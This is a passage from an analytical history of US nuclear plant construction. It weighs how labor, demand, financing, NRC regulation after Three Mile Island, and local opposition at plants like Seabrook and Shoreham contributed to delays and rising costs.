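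The sixfold rise in craft labor is also too steep because the 3.5 hours per kilowatt for 1967 come from a cost estimate for a typical plant, while the 21.6 for later plants come from real projects. Two reports by the U.S. Departments of Labor and Energy, based on surveys of utilities, give a smaller increase. *Projections of Cost, Duration, and On-Site Manual Labor Requirements* (1979) estimated that a 900-megawatt plant started in the South in 1979 would need 15.1 work-hours per kilowatt. Working back with the report's growth rates gives nine or ten hours for a plant started in 1968, well over twice the 3.5 in the table. *Projections of Cost and On-Site Manual-Labor Requirements for Constructing Electric Generating Plants* (1982), which used a sample of 103 nuclear units, found that labor rose 7.8 percent a year between plants started in 1967 and those started in 1978, to about 2.3 times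 the 1967 level. Cost per kilowatt, after inflation, rose 10.5 percent a year, or about threefold.

Materials do not account for most of the doubling in labor. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge that the volume of most materials in a plant had risen by 25 to 50 percent since the early 1970s. Cable grew much faster, so it is a poor guide to materials in general. If labor doubled while the volume of most materials rose by half at most, crews were spending more hours on each ton of material. Some of that time went into inspection and meeting tighter tolerances. Quality control also raised the price of the materials themselves. According to the OTA, structural steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much by the early 1980s as supports of the same quality for an ordinary building. Nuclear projects had been allowed to use the ordinary kind until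 1975, and quality control procedures accounted for nearly all of the difference in price.

The two departments assumed that changing environmental and safety regulations were the main cause of the rising costs, but they did not test this. Work-hours per kilowatt also rose at coal plants, which the NRC did not regulate, by 4.8 percent a year between 1972 and 1980. Among the OTA's 16 nuclear plants, craft labor ranged from 15 to 33 work-hours per kilowatt under the same federal rules, and some of that gap must come from how well owners and contractors ran their sites.

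*Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs* (1981), a study sponsored by the Department of Energy, surveyed more than 1,300 craft workers and foremen at eleven power plant projects and a nuclear processing facility. On average, the workers reported losing 23.1 hours a week to waiting for materials, tools, instructions and inspections, working in overcrowded areas, and fitting in with other crews. They spent another 5.7 hours a week redoing work. That would leave only about 11 hours of a 40-hour week for new work, so the two figures may overlap or the workers may have overestimated. Even so, they reported losing about four times as much time to waiting and crowding as to redoing work, which fits the idea that a design change takes more time through disruption than through the replacement itself. But poor planning also leaves crews without tools and materials, and the survey's averages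 do not separate its effects from those of design changes.

*Factors influencing the motivation and productivity of craftsmen and foremen*, a study of large construction projects, quotes Marjatta Strandell, a construction specialist at the Oregon utility Pacific Power and Light. She estimated that craft productivity on nuclear and fossil-fuel plants had fallen by an average of 4 percent a year since 1970. At that rate, a worker in 1980 would have produced about a third less per hour than in 1970.

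### Falling demand

Utilities ordered plants in the early 1970s expecting demand to grow faster than it did. Electricity use grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years, but only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, a rate that doubles it in 27 years. Oil prices had jumped, and electricity prices, after falling in real terms for 20 years, rose about 4 percent a year between 1970 and 1982.

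Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering how customers would respond to prices or a weaker economy. Their forecasts of new generating capacity peaked in 1972, when they overestimated what they would build in the late 1970s by 25 percent and in the early 1980s by 60 percent. They then lowered their forecasts each year, but for a while many treated slow growth as temporary. Plants they had started under the old forecasts kept coming into service, and spare capacity rose from about 21 percent of peak demand in 1973 to a high of about 37 percent.

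A utility with that much spare capacity had little reason to finish a reactor on time. It could postpone the date for loading fuel, spread the work over more years, and avoid asking customers to pay for a plant they did not yet need. The owner of the Harris project postponed the project's four reactors by an average of 54 months because it had lowered its demand forecast. Even an owner that did not formally postpone a plant had less reason to pay for overtime or extra crews to make up time lost to rework.

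### Scarce money

Utilities borrowed much of the money they spent on construction, which was easy in the early 1970s. Almost 80 percent of them had bond ratings of AA or AAA, the two highest grades, and their shares sold for more than the book value of their assets. Inflation then raised their costs faster than state commissions raised the rates they could charge. By 1974 the average utility's shares sold for less than book value, so each new issue of shares reduced the value of the existing ones. That year Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, failed to pay a quarterly dividend, which made investors more cautious about the whole industry.

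From September to November 1974, owners delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites for financial reasons. They delayed some, including those at Catawba and McGuire in the Carolinas, because of the general shortage of capital in 1974 and 1975. At other sites, such as Limerick in Pennsylvania, slower growth in demand had made the cost hard to justify.

State rules on electricity rates made the shortage of money worse. Many commissions did not let a utility charge customers for a plant until it was running, although a few allowed some of the cost earlier. Until then, the utility's reported earnings included an allowance for the money tied up in construction, but this allowance provided no cash to pay contractors. In 1976 Missouri voters prohibited utilities from charging for unfinished plants, and Union Electric deferred both of its Callaway reactors as a result.

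Slowing construction was expensive. Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay during construction cost $10.6 million for an 1,100-megawatt reactor due in 1987, made up of replacement power, inflation in building costs and interest on the money already spent. According to Keller, one study put interest and inflation at up to 40 percent of a plant's total cost. But a utility that could not sell its bonds needed to cut spending that year, even if the plant would eventually cost more. A longer build also gave regulators more time to issue new rules before the plant was finished, so a delay caused by a shortage of money could lead to more rework.

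### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

Ehrlich's study for the CBO started with the 91 reactors that had construction permits in August 1977. He left out two that had been canceled and five with no scheduled work. For the other 84, he started from the fuel-loading date the utility announced when it received its permit and counted every later postponement as delay. He assigned each postponement to a cause using the brief reasons that utilities gave the NRC. If a reason was unclear, he telephoned the utility or the NRC. He also checked his judgments by calling the owners of a random sample of the reactors.

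Sixteen reactors had no delay. Delays across all 84 reactors totaled 2,189 months, an average of 26 months per reactor. Ehrlich also compared three groups of six reactors at different stages of construction.

| Cause of delay | All 84 reactors (months per reactor) | Share of total | Six reactors about 1% complete | Six about 30% complete | Six about 97% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 7.1 | 27% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
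| Financing | 5.0 | 19% | 12.8 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Public sector | 5.0 | 19% | 7.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% | 1.0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% | none | none | 14.5 |
| Labor | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Total | 26.1 | 100% | 29.7 | 19.7 | 45.0 |

"Public sector" includes courts and state votes as well as the NRC. Ehrlich attributed only about 173 months of delay to the NRC, or about two months per reactor, mostly for changes it required during construction. The public-sector category also includes delays such as Callaway's, where voters had acted but the immediate problem was money. "Project management" covers unexpected design problems, late equipment and poor scheduling. At the Cook plant in Michigan, for example, Westinghouse had to redesign the containment's ice condensers, which use ice to absorb steam after an accident.

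On these figures, demand and financing caused 12 of the 26 months of delay. Ehrlich concluded that once a plant had its construction permit, changes in the NRC's behavior would have little effect on when it was finished. He thought better planning of regional power needs and easier access to capital would do more.

Regulation mattered much more before construction. The 24 permit reviews that Ehrlich studied overran by an average of ten months. He attributes the delays to safety, environmental questions and public participation, and in five cases to late information or slow bureaucracy. At Palo Verde in Arizona and Skagit in Washington State, the NRC had difficulty getting final reports from the U.S. Geological Survey. Only one of the 24 projects was late because the utility had reconsidered its need for power. But the sample includes only projects that received permits, so it omits those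 that their owners had postponed and that were still waiting for one.

The ten months of permit delays and the 26 months of delay during construction add up to 36 months per reactor. The permit delays and the NRC's two months during construction make up a third of that, which matches Ehrlich's conclusion that changes to the regulatory process could affect about one-third of all delay. Rivlin had given the House subcommittee much the same estimate in July 1978, when Congress was considering a bill to speed up licensing.

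The GAO and the NRC had disagreed about this a year earlier. Keller's report for the GAO emphasized changing safety requirements, public opposition, state reviews and court decisions. He found that limited work authorizations, which the NRC had hoped to issue within ten months of an application, were taking an average of 18. In six recent cases, state requirements had prevented utilities from starting earlier. After a federal appeals court struck down part of an NRC rule in July 1976, the agency stopped issuing construction permits until November. The NRC replied that licensing was not the dominant cause of long lead times and that most delay came from high capital costs, lower forecasts of demand and construction problems. Both could be right, because Keller was explaining what kept the NRC from speeding up licensing, while the NRC was explaining why plants were late. Ehrlich's count is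 better evidence because neither the GAO nor the NRC broke the delays down by cause.

### Where the count falls short

Ehrlich's method misses any delay that a utility expected, because he treated the utility's first announced schedule as the shortest feasible construction time. Owners' schedules had grown by almost two years in a decade. If a utility added six months to its first schedule for a stricter rule, those six months do not count as delay. For permit reviews, the method also leaves out the 11 months by which the NRC's target exceeded the average review for a 1967 permit.

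Rivlin testified that total lead time had grown by four years. She attributed 6 to 12 months of this to new environmental rules and larger reactors, and called the other 36 to 42 months delays, a third of which regulation could explain. Together, the new rules, larger reactors and regulatory delays account for 20 to 24 months, or nearly half of the increase, although some of that is due to reactor size alone. So even if two-thirds of the delays had other causes, as the CBO claimed, regulation could have caused more than a third of the increase in lead time.

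The study also ended early, when its average reactor was only 27 percent complete. The Energy Information Administration later found that plants started between 1970 and 1975 missed their original dates by more than five years on average. The agency's sample and end points differ somewhat from Ehrlich's, but Ehrlich probably counted less than half of the eventual delay.

His table suggests that the causes changed as a plant neared completion. Among the six reactors that were almost finished, project management, labor and materials accounted for 22 of the 45 months, and demand and financing for only about three. Early in a project, an owner could postpone the plant cheaply. Later, the owner had spent most of the money, and the remaining work was pipes, cables and inspections, where changes caused the most trouble. The nearly finished plants were also further along when demand fell, which helps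 explain the difference. Each group has only six reactors, so one plant can distort an average. The youngest group's average of 7.7 months of public-sector delay came from a single reactor that a state referendum had held up for 46 months.

One cause of delay can also hide another, as both Ehrlich and Rivlin acknowledged. Utilities sometimes made components stronger or more complicated than necessary so that NRC staff or intervenors would not object to them. If such a component then caused problems, the CBO would have blamed the utility's management, although the utility had designed it that way because of the regulator. A delay that seems to come from the regulator can also come from the utility. At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, the NRC believed that the utility had prolonged the safety review while it waited for an antitrust dispute to end. At Catawba, the utility postponed the reactors because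 it lacked money, but the NRC's review of their emergency cooling design would have delayed them anyway.

The CBO found little sign that regulation had caused the shortage of money by making investors wary of nuclear power. Most financial delays came in late 1974 and early 1975, when capital was scarce for everyone, and a New York State study found that investors paid no less for the securities of utilities that used nuclear fuel than for those that used coal. But regulation could still have contributed by making plants more expensive. A utility had to raise about three times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, for a plant started in 1978 as for one started in 1967. To the extent that new rules caused that increase, they contributed to the delays that Ehrlich attributed to financing.

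His own figures also don't fully support his claim that about 80 percent of construction delay came from private decisions unrelated to the NRC. The private causes in his table add up to 72 percent. The rest is unexplained delay at ten older reactors whose owners had reported postponements without giving a reason.

A later study for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, examined deliberate delays directly. According to the OTA's summary, the average time from construction permit to commercial operation rose from about 60 months to about 80 for plants with permits issued between 1966 and 1971, and was about 120 for those with permits from 1971 to 1974. In the later group, plants whose owners had deliberately delayed them significantly took only about ten months longer than the others. Deliberate delay therefore explains at most a quarter of the 40-month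 increase from 80 to 120. Much of the rest may have come after 1979, since many of these plants were still under construction when the accident happened.

The researchers also looked more closely at 26 plants and found that most owners had held up construction by an average of 2.5 months, while a smaller group had held it up by 27. (The OTA gives the sizes of the two groups as 22 and 8, which add up to 30, so at least one of these figures is wrong.) An owner whose plant was already late could announce a postponement without delaying it further. If this was common, some of the months that Ehrlich attributed to demand and financing would have been lost on the building site anyway.

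The same utilities built coal plants during the same slump and with the same shortage of capital, but the average time from ordering the boiler to commercial operation rose only from 58 months to about 60. This makes it hard to blame money and demand alone for the longer nuclear schedules, though it doesn't rule out that explanation. A utility that had to cut spending could save more by postponing a reactor than a coal plant, and could still use new coal plants to replace expensive oil.

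## 1979 to 1982: what Three Mile Island changed for plants under construction

Most of the reactors in the CBO's count were still unfinished on March 28, 1979, when the second unit at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The NRC spent the next two years writing new requirements and applied them to both operating plants and plants under construction. For part of that time it also stopped issuing operating licenses. The accident clearly delayed some plants, but the length of the delay is harder to determine because many plants were already years late and several demanding requirements from the same period were unrelated to the accident.

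### The accident and what the NRC took from it

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument seemed to show too much water in the system. The top of the core boiled dry, and about half of the core melted.

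Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned inside the containment that afternoon. The containment held and little radiation escaped. Two days later the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area, mostly without a plan to follow. The NRC describes the accident as the most serious in the history of U.S. commercial nuclear power.

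The new requirements closely followed the sequence of events in the accident. Owners had to train operators better and put an engineer on every shift to advise them. They had to install instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves and warned when the core was losing water. They also had to review the layout of their control rooms. Other requirements dealt with hydrogen and evacuation.

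### The licensing pause and the new requirements

The NRC issued no operating licenses for eleven months after the accident. In October 1979 the commissioners announced that they would decide on each new license themselves. On February 29, 1980, they let the Tennessee Valley Authority load fuel at Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee and run it at low power. In August 1980 they granted a full-power license to North Anna 2 in Virginia, the first since the accident.

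A plant that was ready in March 1979 could therefore have lost about 11 months before loading fuel, or about 17 months before running at full power. Few plants were that close to completion. A plant still two years away lost no time directly, although the NRC staff who would review its application were busy with the accident.

An NRC task force published its first recommendations in July 1979, and a commission appointed by President Carter reported in October. In May 1980 the NRC combined these and other proposals in an action plan, NUREG-0660, which included studies for its own staff as well as work for plant owners. On September 5, 1980, the NRC sent holders of construction permits and owners of operating plants a letter, *Preliminary Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), which listed the requirements approved so far and stated that they applied to both groups. At the end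 of October the NRC put the approved items into a single document, NUREG-0737, with deadlines and more detailed instructions.

The NRC published its emergency planning rule in August 1980, and it took effect that November. The rule required plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a plant from a radioactive cloud, and to keep contaminated food and water from people within about 50 miles. Officials had to be able to alert the public in the inner zone within about 15 minutes. The NRC could not issue an operating license until it had reasonable assurance that the plans would work, and it relied on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to judge the state and local plans. In July 1982 the NRC relaxed the rule so that a plant could load fuel and run at up to 5 percent of full power before FEMA had judged those plans.

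Under the emergency planning rule, counties and states had to help write the plans, so neither a plant's owner nor the NRC fully controlled its schedule. Disputes over evacuation later held up finished reactors at Shoreham in New York and Seabrook in New Hampshire.

Several other requirements came from problems the NRC had found before the accident or while investigating something else.

| Date | NRC action | Origin |
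|---|---|---|
| March 8, 1979 | Bulletin 79-02: check the bolts and plates that anchor pipe supports to concrete | Failed supports at Millstone 1 in Connecticut in 1978 |
| March 13, 1979 | Order to shut five operating plants; Bulletin 79-07 followed in April | An error in a computer program for earthquake loads on pipes |
| July 2, 1979 | Bulletin 79-14: check that pipes as built match the earthquake calculations | Differences between pipes and drawings, found during the earlier checks |
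| July 1979 to October 1980 | Task force recommendations, NUREG-0660 and NUREG-0737 | Three Mile Island |
| August 1980 | Emergency planning rule | Three Mile Island, with zones from a report published in December 1978 |
| November 1980 | Fire protection rule | The 1975 Browns Ferry fire |

The NRC issued the first bulletin on pipe supports 20 days before the accident and shut the five plants 15 days before it. The July bulletin continued the same investigation. The accident probably made the NRC enforce these requirements more strictly, and owners had to meet them at the same time as the others. But a plant that rebuilt its pipe supports in 1980 did not do so because of Three Mile Island. The 10-mile and 50-mile zones also came from earlier work, a joint report that the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency published three months before the accident.

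### What the work involved

Three examples show the range of jobs that a half-built plant faced.

**Emergency rooms and vents.** NUREG-0737 required a technical support center, a room where engineers could advise the operators during an accident without crowding the control room. Guidance from early 1981 called for space for at least 25 people, within a two-minute walk of the control room and with similar protection from radiation. Few half-built plants had a suitable empty room, so owners had to convert offices or add to a building, then supply ventilation, shielding and data from the plant's instruments. Owners also had to fit vents that operators could open remotely to release trapped gas from the top of the reactor. Each vent was a short pipe that needed valves, emergency power, cables, controls and supports strong enough to withstand an earthquake.

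The NRC was also slow to settle some of the details. Eisenhut's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*, a supplement to NUREG-0737 issued in January 1983, was still explaining how owners should carry out control room reviews and design the displays that would summarize a plant's safety. Owners risked having to redo these items if they finished them early and delaying their operating licenses if they waited.

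The risk from hydrogen was greatest in plants with smaller or weaker containments, including those with ice condensers. At Sequoyah, the Tennessee Valley Authority installed electric igniters to burn hydrogen in small amounts before it could build up. Duke Power used a similar system at its McGuire plant in North Carolina. The igniters were small, but engineers had to show that repeated burning would not damage the containment or the equipment inside it.

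Bulletins 79-02 and 79-14 covered pipes and their supports, so they affected many more parts of the plant. Bulletin 79-02 required owners to recalculate the loads on the bolts that hold the supports' steel plates to concrete, test the bolts and replace weak ones. When a pipe pulls on a plate, the plate can bend and act as a lever, which puts more load on the bolts than engineers would calculate for a rigid plate. Bulletin 79-14 required inspectors to compare the pipes, valves and supports with the drawings used in the earthquake analysis. If a support was in the wrong place or a valve was heavier than assumed, engineers had to repeat the analysis and sometimes order a new support. A plant with most of its pipes in place had thousands of supports to check, while one that had only poured its foundations could make most of the changes on paper.

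According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), the changes that had been expensive to make to existing reactors would fit easily into new designs. But utilities were no longer ordering new reactors.

### Estimates of months and dollars

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from a report that the NRC sent Congress in January 1981. The agency expected owners to finish 13 plants in 1981 and 1982 a total of 90 months before it was ready to license them. Senators examined the estimate that March in hearings that the U.S. Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works published as *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing Delays* (1981). The committee's records attribute the 90 months to 12 of the 13 plants, an average of seven and a half months for each of those 12.

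Testifying for three industry groups, William Lee, the president of Duke Power, estimated that waiting would cost $30 million to $40 million per plant per month, or $2.7 billion to $3.6 billion for the 90 plant-months of delay. Including plants due in 1983, he expected a total of $7 billion to $10 billion. The monthly figure covered interest and replacement power but not the modifications themselves. At that rate, a delay of seven and a half months would cost $225 million to $300 million per plant.

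Lee's monthly figure is about three to four times the $10.6 million Ehrlich estimated for a delay during construction. Delaying a finished plant costs more because the owner is paying interest on nearly the plant's full cost and would otherwise be selling power. At the same hearing, Senator Steve Symms put the cost of keeping the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island idle at $12 million a month. That reactor was older and smaller than most of the new ones, which helps explain the lower figure, but Lee also had a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

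The 90 months are probably too high as well, because the forecast depended on when owners would finish building, and licensing can delay a plant only after it is built. Lee argued that the delays would be longer than forecast because utilities expected to finish somewhat earlier than the NRC assumed. But owners' estimates for the 1970–71 plants had been 22 months too short on average, even when the plants were 90 percent complete. If each of the 12 plants took only eight more months to finish, most of the forecast delay would disappear.

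NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie was also more cautious than the total suggests. He thought the delays after the accident had severely affected at most nine units, and probably no more than six. One of them, McGuire, was already waiting for its license. Senator Alan Simpson, who chaired the hearing, said McGuire was not expected to get it for another year. The plant was in commercial operation by December 1981, about eight months after the hearing.

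Plants also had to wait longer after a licensing board approved their operating licenses. Before the accident, the board's approval took effect at once. The NRC suspended that rule in November 1979 so that an appeal board and the commissioners could review each decision first. The new procedure allowed 60 days for the appeal board and 20 for the commissioners, but Lee testified that the appeal board's chairman expected its review to take as long as seven months. A finished plant had no other work to do during the review, so the wait directly delayed its operation.

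### Were the changes needed?

Lee did not object to most of the safety improvements. He told Symms that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island should restart once its owner completed the modifications the industry had made after the accident. But he complained about how the NRC handled the improvements. Fewer than 200 of its 3,200 employees worked directly on reactor licensing, he said, and a December 1980 order allowed parties to reargue the accident requirements at each plant. At McGuire, a licensing board held several weeks of hearings on hydrogen, although the NRC had already accepted much the same design at Sequoyah.

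Commissioners Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford attributed the repeated hearings to the legal status of the items in NUREG-0737, which were guidelines rather than binding regulations. An owner could therefore argue that an item was unnecessary, and an intervenor could argue that it was too weak. The NRC's staff was drafting regulations that would have closed off most of these arguments. Issuing the requirements as guidelines was quick, but individual licensing boards then had to spend time on questions that a general rule could have settled.

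When Simpson asked what else had lengthened the process, Lee named changing earthquake requirements and the operating license hearings. He said that plants across the country had been nearly ready to run when their owners had to modify them for "a new theoretical earthquake". His account fits the history of the 1979 pipe bulletins, and it is notable because he could easily have blamed the accident.

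Ellyn Weiss, general counsel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the word "delay". If a plant stood finished for nine months while its owner produced an acceptable emergency plan, she said, the time was necessary and Congress should not try to shorten it. She used the word only for time lost to scheduling conflicts or a shortage of NRC staff, and wanted Congress to pay for more reviewers. She agreed that the process was inefficient. Utilities were filing for operating licenses when plants were little more than half complete, and hearings then began months before the staff had finished its review.

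Weiss also argued that intervenors had been right about safety. Before the accident, intervenors in the case of the Black Fox plant in Oklahoma had warned that equipment the NRC did not classify as safety-related could cause a serious accident. The licensing board dismissed their sequence of failures as incredible. At Three Mile Island, equipment in that class, including the stuck valve, helped cause the accident. This is good evidence against Lee's claim that the hearings were an unnecessary "circus", though it does not show that more hearings would have found this fault. Weiss's definition of delay is reasonable for judging the regulator, but the utility pays interest on a late plant even when there is a good reason for the delay.

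The NRC was divided over the remedy. It asked Congress for authority to let finished plants run at up to 5 percent of full power before their hearings ended. Hendrie wanted that authority to extend to full power, while commissioner John Ahearne wanted to make it harder to bring weak objections to a hearing. After visiting utilities in 1981, a group of senior NRC managers warned that the agency was requiring so many changes at once that it might be creating a safety problem.

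### Plants finished before and after the accident

Utilities had stopped starting new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often treated as the turning point. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* dates the last construction start before 2013 to 1977. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no plant in operation or under active construction as of 1984 had been ordered since 1974. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that construction delays increased dramatically after the accident and the cost of unfinished plants soared. It also says the United States stopped building reactors as a result, which gets the order of events wrong, though the accident may have persuaded some owners to cancel plants.

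Costs had also risen steeply before the accident. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives individual reactors' overnight costs, which exclude interest and price rises during construction. Among the 48 American reactors begun from 1967 on and finished before the accident, these costs rose from about $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* gives the increase as 190 percent.

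Another 51 reactors from the same period were still unfinished in March 1979. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses the same data to describe a rise in cost from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 after the accident. But $11,000 is the top of the range for the later plants, so this compares a typical early plant with the most expensive late one. Pielke also writes that building times had reached 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, well above the Energy Information Administration's average of 107 months, from site preparation to commercial operation, for plants begun in 1968–69 and typically finished in 1977.

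Plants finished after the accident took longer and cost more than those finished before it, but comparing the two groups exaggerates the accident's effect. Suppose owners begin ten plants on January 1, 1970, and the plants take 80, 90, 100 and so on up to 170 months to build. The accident happens almost 111 months later and affects none of them. The four plants finished before it average 95 months and the six finished after it average 145, a 50-month gap that comes entirely from sorting the plants by when they were finished.

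Electricity use also fell in 1982, which gave owners another reason to postpone plants. The interest rate that banks charged their best customers reached 21.5 percent in December 1980, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes how each delay in completion added to the cost of a utility's debt. Overnight costs exclude this added interest, an omission that Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. The omission helps in measuring the effect of new rules because it removes the direct effect of high interest rates. It does not remove the indirect effect, because an owner that slowed work to save cash still had to pay for more years of engineers and supervisors.

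Leaving out long-delayed plants that were canceled has the opposite effect, making the later group look faster than it was. Marble Hill in Indiana, canceled in 1985, and Midland in Michigan, canceled in 1986, are two examples on the NRC's list of plants that had construction permits but never ran.

The Energy Information Administration's figures allow a rough estimate of how much delay the accident could have caused. A plant begun at the start of 1971 that took its group's average of 132 months had been under construction for 99 months when the accident happened. Its owner had planned on 59 months, so it was already 40 months late. The accident could have caused at most 33 of its 73 months of delay, and only if the plant would otherwise have been ready to run that day.

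The trend before the accident suggests a smaller effect. Average construction time rose by 16 months between the plants of 1966–67 and those of 1968–69. Another rise of 16 months would have brought the 1970–71 plants to 123 months, nine fewer than they took. Two points make a weak trend, and the increase might not have continued. The 1968–69 average also includes a few plants that were still under construction when the accident happened. But nine months is similar to the NRC's forecast of seven and a half.

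This check does not work for plants begun in 1974 and 1975. A typical one was about 51 months into construction in March 1979 and was not due until late 1980, so all of its slippage came after the accident. It was also at the stage when changes to pipes, cables and buildings would cause the most rework. These plants took 132 months on average, no longer than the plants of 1970–71, but the sample's cut-off probably makes that figure too low. If the accident added more than nine months for any group of plants, it was probably this one.

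The new requirements did not force every owner into a long build. Florida Power and Light received a construction permit for St. Lucie 2 in May 1977 and began commercial operation 75 months later, in August 1983, even though the accident happened less than two years into the work. St. Lucie 2 was a favorable case because the company had already built a reactor at the same site, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that several utilities had met their budgets and schedules under the regulations of the early 1980s.

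## 1973 to 1996: lawsuits, emergency plans and rebuilt work at individual plants

The causes of delay differed widely from plant to plant, which group averages don't show. Shoreham, on Long Island, stood finished for more than four years because the county refused to help plan an evacuation. The owners of Zimmer, in Ohio, abandoned a nearly complete reactor because they could not prove that its parts were sound. The table below lists five plants that ran into different kinds of trouble and one that avoided most of it. The last column gives the time from the construction permit to commercial operation or, for Zimmer and Shoreham, to the decision to abandon the reactor.

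| Plant | Construction permit | Owner's early target | Fuel loading | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon 1, California | April 1968 | Early 1970s | November 1983 | Commercial operation, May 1985 | 204 |
| Zimmer, Ohio | October 1972 | Mid-1970s | Never | Abandoned as a nuclear plant, January 1984 | 135 |
| Watts Bar 1, Tennessee | January 1973 | Late 1970s | November 1995 | Commercial operation, May 1996 | 280 |
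| Shoreham, New York | April 1973 | 1973 | December 1984 | Owner agreed to close it, February 1989 | 190 |
| Seabrook 1, New Hampshire | July 1976 | 1979 | October 1986 | Commercial operation, August 1990 | 169 |
| St. Lucie 2, Florida | May 1977 | Late 1982 | April 1983 | Commercial operation, August 1983 | 75 |

### What intervenors could do

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a license might affect could ask to take part in the hearing. People who lived near a plant usually qualified, but they also had to offer at least one contention, a specific claim about what was wrong with the application, and give a basis for it. Once the licensing board admitted them, they could demand documents, question witnesses for the utility and the NRC, and call their own. They could appeal the decision within the NRC and then to a federal appeals court. They paid for their own lawyers and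 experts.

None of this stopped construction automatically. To halt construction during an appeal, intervenors generally had to show that they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. They could also petition the NRC staff to stop work at a plant, but the staff could refuse.

State and local governments had the same rights in hearings and some powers of their own. The NRC usually waited for state approvals before it acted on an application. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The Office of Technology Assessment identified emergency planning as local governments' main source of leverage over a plant's operation.

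The Supreme Court had narrowed one route to delay in April 1978, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which covered two disputes. In the case over the Vermont Yankee plant, environmental groups objected to a rule on how to count the effects of nuclear waste when licensing a reactor. The AEC had held a hearing on the rule without allowing cross-examination. The federal appeals court in Washington found the procedure inadequate in July 1976, so the NRC stopped issuing construction permits until that November. In the other case, about the Midland plant in Michigan, the same court ruled that the AEC should have looked harder at energy conservation as an alternative to building.

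The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both rulings. It held that, except in very rare circumstances, judges could not make an agency follow more procedures than the law required, and that intervenors who wanted an agency to study an alternative had to explain their case well enough for the agency to respond. Courts could still overturn a decision that lacked support in the record or violated a statute, so the Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental reviews remained in force. The NRC no longer had to guess which extra procedures a court might demand. The decision made little difference to either plant, since Vermont Yankee was already running and Midland's owner canceled it after serious construction problems.

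### Seabrook and Shoreham

Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors on the coast at Seabrook, near the Massachusetts border. Tunnels would draw in seawater for cooling and return it warmer, which required approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In November 1976, four months after the NRC issued the construction permits, the EPA's regional administrator withdrew his earlier approval. An NRC appeal board suspended the permits in January 1977. The head of the EPA then approved the tunnels, and work resumed that summer. In February 1978 a federal appeals court overturned this approval. The NRC stopped work again in July, and the EPA approved the tunnels once more in August. Together, the two stoppages lasted about seven months.

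Seabrook also drew some of the largest protests against any American plant. *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports nuclear power, lists occupations of construction sites among the causes of delay. Its example is a May 1977 protest at Seabrook that led to more than 1,400 arrests. But the NRC had already suspended the permits by then, so the protest itself could not have caused much delay.

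The owner's finances were a greater problem. In April 1984 the company nearly ran out of cash, and it stopped almost all work for part of the year. The owners also gave up on the second reactor. They finished the first in 1986 and loaded its fuel that October, 123 months after the construction permit.

By then the plant had a new opponent, Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis. Six towns in his state lay within the 10-mile emergency zone, and in September 1986 he refused to submit evacuation plans for them, arguing that no plan could protect the people there, including the summer crowds on the beaches. In November 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could approve a plan the utility wrote. The agency would assume that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they had refused to help beforehand.

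The company wrote such a plan, but went bankrupt in January 1988 while it waited. The NRC allowed low-power tests in May 1989 and issued a full-power license in March 1990, 41 months after fuel loading. The owner caused some of the delay in the last year. During a test in June 1989, operators failed to shut down the reactor when the procedure required it, and the NRC would not let them restart it until the company had dealt with the lapse.

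Long Island Lighting Company expected Shoreham to be running by 1973, but received its construction permit only that April. It had applied in 1968 and then enlarged the design from about 540 to 820 megawatts, which added to the review. A local group, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, contested the permit in hearings that ran from 1970 to early 1973. Construction then took more than eleven years. The company and its contractors were responsible for a good part of that time. New York's utility regulators later ruled that imprudent management had added about $1.4 billion to the cost.

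Suffolk County decided in February 1983 that no evacuation plan could work, because Long Island is narrow and has few roads out. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. At first their opposition caused no delay, because the plant was not ready. In August 1983 the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during testing, and inspectors found cracks in the other two. The repairs and retests took until well into 1984, and the company loaded fuel that December.

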